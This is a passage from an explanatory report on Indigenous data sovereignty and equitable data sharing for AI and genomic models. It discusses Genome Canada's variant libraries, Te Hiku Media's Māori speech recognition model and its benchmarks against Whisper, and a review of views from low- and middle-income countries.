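| Indigenous-governed library | Indigenous Background Variant Library | Kept |
| Both libraries | Each of the two | Removed in the national library, kept in the other |

Removing the identifiers from the national library makes it harder to run a study like the ones on the Havasupai. But it also prevents developers who use that library from checking how well a model works for Indigenous patients or giving those patients' records more weight, so the identifiers matter a great deal for local performance. If someone chooses only the national library, their data will add to the total but do little to fill the gap that Tsosie describes.

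The Indigenous-governed library keeps the identifiers for this reason. It is meant to provide reference data for diagnosing First Nations, Inuit and Métis patients, and a committee controls its use. It will be much smaller than the national library, so a model trained on it alone would be subject to the noise of a small sample. In principle, the two libraries could train a model jointly without merging their records.

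A second difficulty is that individuals choose among the options even though sovereignty belongs to communities. The projects must follow the OCAP principles and the Indigenous chapter of Canada's research ethics policy, which may give a community a say before anyone is asked to choose. But the options do not specify what happens when a person wants to share their data and their nation objects.

Genome Canada acknowledges that it set up governance project by project instead of starting with a framework for the whole initiative, which it was still developing after launch. Critics warned that treating Indigenous governance and consent as later additions risks repeating extractive research. Genome Canada agrees and promises earlier consultation. The four options are therefore a useful design to study, but not yet a success. Figures on how many people choose each option would be especially informative.

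Programmes elsewhere differ in how much power they give communities. *Barriers and Considerations for Diagnosing Rare Diseases in Indigenous Populations* describes an Australian genomic collection whose majority-Indigenous governing board has custody of the samples and controls their use. The collection also offers to return historical samples. In the United States, the All of Us research programme convened a Native advisory group in 2019. *Health technology design considerations specific to Indigenous Data Sovereignty and implementation science* reports concerns that this was not enough consultation.

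### Te Hiku Media's speech data

Te Hiku Media is a charitable broadcaster that belongs to five Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand. It wanted software to transcribe its archive of Māori speech, which required recordings paired with text, and it acted without waiting for an outside project to offer it terms.

Te Hiku offered a $5,000 prize to the community group that recorded the most phrases. *Chicken-and-egg problem* (2022) reports that it had 310 hours of recordings within ten days. One contributor, Te Mihinga Komen, recorded 4,000 phrases and recalls being promised that Te Hiku would act as a guardian, "but you still own your audio". Because people were also competing for a prize, the response doesn't show how much that promise mattered by itself. Te Hiku has also kept control of its archive by building its own platform for the recordings instead of uploading them to global ones,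 whose terms require users to sign over certain rights, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*.

OpenAI, by contrast, trained its general speech recogniser, Whisper, on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, of which 1,381 hours (0.2 percent) were in Māori (Chandran, 2023, *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*). Te Hiku's language project responded by asking where the data came from and who had given permission, in a post that Willison (2023) quotes.

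#### How its model compares

TIME's *Peter-Lucas Jones* (2024), a profile of Te Hiku's chief executive, reports that the organisation's model transcribes Māori with 92 percent accuracy and outperforms similar attempts by big technology companies. In *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, Te Hiku researchers Duncan, Leoni and colleagues tested successive versions of the model against Whisper and a model from Meta. Te Hiku's word error rate, roughly the share of words a model gets wrong, fell from 27 to 10 percent. Its network has 120 million parameters, compared with Whisper's 1.55 billion.

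They measured this on a test set that Te Hiku built because it distrusted the standard one, FLEURS. The Māori part of FLEURS consists of translated Wikipedia sentences read by four people, two of whom pronounce the language poorly. Te Hiku's set has 37 speakers and uses interviews, meetings and ordinary conversation. As Te Hiku's model improved on native speakers, it got steadily worse on FLEURS.

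Which model is better therefore depends on the test. ElevenLabs, which sells a competing product, lists FLEURS error rates of 36.5 percent for one version of Whisper and 15.6 percent for its own system. Neither figure can be compared with Te Hiku's 10 percent, which comes from a different test.

Te Hiku's test is more relevant to its own community, but it favours the far north's variety of Māori, and outsiders can't repeat the comparison because Te Hiku keeps the test private. The models compared also date from 2024 or earlier, and general speech recognisers may have improved since.

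#### Trade-offs inside the community

The conflict between global and local performance remained when the community took charge. As the model got better on native speakers born before 1930, it became slightly worse on younger first-language speakers and on speech that mixes Māori and English. Duncan and colleagues call this loss acceptable because restoring the native sound is the community's priority, though they also say that younger first-language speakers and second-language learners are the largest groups and the most likely users. An organiser who weighted each group by its number of users might well have chosen differently, but the people who made this choice are accountable to the tribes it affects.

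Te Hiku also turned down a new version of a model despite its lower overall error rate. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes how this version no longer handled a feature of the local dialect. Many native speakers in the region pronounce "wh" as "h", so that *whakarongo* (to listen) sounds like "hakarongo". Earlier versions spelled such words correctly, but the new one sometimes split them into nonsense.

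The team suspected that the dialect problem came from the 930 hours of English recordings it had added, in which an "h" sound nearly always goes with the letter h. It held back the release and added about 90 hours of Māori recordings from around the country, plus more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switches between the two languages. The additions fixed the problem and lowered the overall error rate further. Leoni and colleagues did not test them separately, so it isn't clear which one was responsible. Language specialists had to read the transcripts to find the fault, because it did not show in the overall error rate.

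Some evidence also suggests that Te Hiku would give up accuracy to keep control. It fine-tuned Whisper on its own data and got much lower error rates, but said it would not deploy such a model because of how OpenAI had obtained its data. A participant that cared only about local performance would have used the model. This account comes from a Best of AI summary of a Te Hiku blog post, so the details should be treated with some caution.

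Other communities may struggle to copy this. Te Hiku had decades of recordings, staff who knew the language well, and seven years of government funding. That money supports Papa Reo, a project that aims partly to let smaller Indigenous communities build their own tools, according to The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*.

### What people in poorer countries count as equitable

Cases like these show little about what most people would want. A 2015 review, *Views of Ethical Best Practices in Sharing Individual-Level Data*, found only five empirical studies of views on sharing health data, and all sampled researchers and reviewers in rich countries.

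Evertsz, Bull and Pratt (2023), in *What constitutes equitable data sharing in global health research?*, looked for views from low- and middle-income countries. They searched four databases for English-language articles published from 2015 to September 2020, screened 672 and kept 15, then found 11 more through the references. Of the 26 articles, ten were interview-type studies, six were case studies, nine were commentaries or conceptual papers, and only one was a quantitative survey. The reviewers sorted what the articles said into themes.

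The most common worry was that researchers in rich countries would take the data, publish the results and win the next grants, while those who had collected the data went on collecting. To prevent this, the articles called for:

- authorship or equivalent academic credit for the people who collected the data, since a line in the acknowledgements was not enough
- embargo periods, so that they can publish first
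- secondary research that serves the communities the data came from, with results sent back to them
- help with the cost of managing data, and training so that local researchers can do their own analyses
- agreements that somebody can actually enforce

All 26 articles mentioned a lack of resources. Some researchers had no secure internet connection, and some paid for their work themselves. Federated learning would ease the fear of rivals getting hold of the raw data, but it requires each site to run its own computers and employ people who can maintain them, so it could shut out the institutions with the least money.

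The list also reflects researchers' interests more than patients'. Authorship is a form of reciprocity, but it benefits the scientist who ran the study, not the villagers who gave blood. An organiser could meet most of the researchers' demands and still deliver a model that works badly for those villagers.

Evertsz and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is narrow. Sixteen of the 26 articles came from institutions or projects linked to one funder, the Wellcome Trust, and 23 had at least one author based in a rich country. The articles lacked views from South America and the Middle East. None of the three reviewers comes from a low- or middle-income country, and one of them did nearly all the coding.

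The review therefore shows which concerns recur, but not what proportion of people hold them. People interviewed about sharing in general might also decide differently about a particular offer. To find out, researchers would have to vary the terms of real invitations and count who accepts. They would also have to follow the resulting models to see whether communities that set conditions got better models.

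### Disagreement within communities

People in the same position often want different things. In the review, some called for open access to data, though most thought the likely harms outweighed the benefits. Some wanted data to be held by a custodian with duties to everyone concerned, while others wanted to own it and have the right to restrict access. Some community representatives were content for the benefits to go to the wider public instead of their own community, because they saw health data as a public good.

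Māori views vary too. Chandran reports that Indigenous experts see tools like Whisper both as a way to revive their languages and as a threat to their rights. 1News' *'What is real?* (2025) interviewed Keegan, a Māori researcher who built a synthetic voice that speaks in a tribal dialect. Keegan said that under New Zealand law the speaker gives up the right to the voice, but that from a Māori perspective the better question is who should be its guardian. Keegan's group was still discussing the answer.

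These disagreements affect individuals. A person with an undiagnosed disease may want their genome in every database that will take it, while their community's leaders worry about what the data could reveal about everyone. Both positions are reasonable. The patient may lose a chance at a diagnosis if the leaders refuse, but going ahead anyway puts some of their relatives' genetic information in the database without their consent.

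Many people also have no obvious body to decide for them. *A workshop considering genetic research and data collection* deals with American Indian and Alaska Native people outside tribal jurisdiction, where no tribal council may be able to authorise or stop a study. Workshop participants saw solidarity as a duty extending beyond one's own tribe, including to peoples without federal recognition, but this did not settle who should sign the agreement.

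The yes or no an organiser gets from a community is therefore the outcome of a political process, and a different process might have given a different answer. The theory treats the community as a single participant with a single sub-population, which leaves out the members who lost the argument. Te Hiku's test set makes at least some of them visible, because it measures performance separately for older native speakers, younger speakers and bilingual speech.
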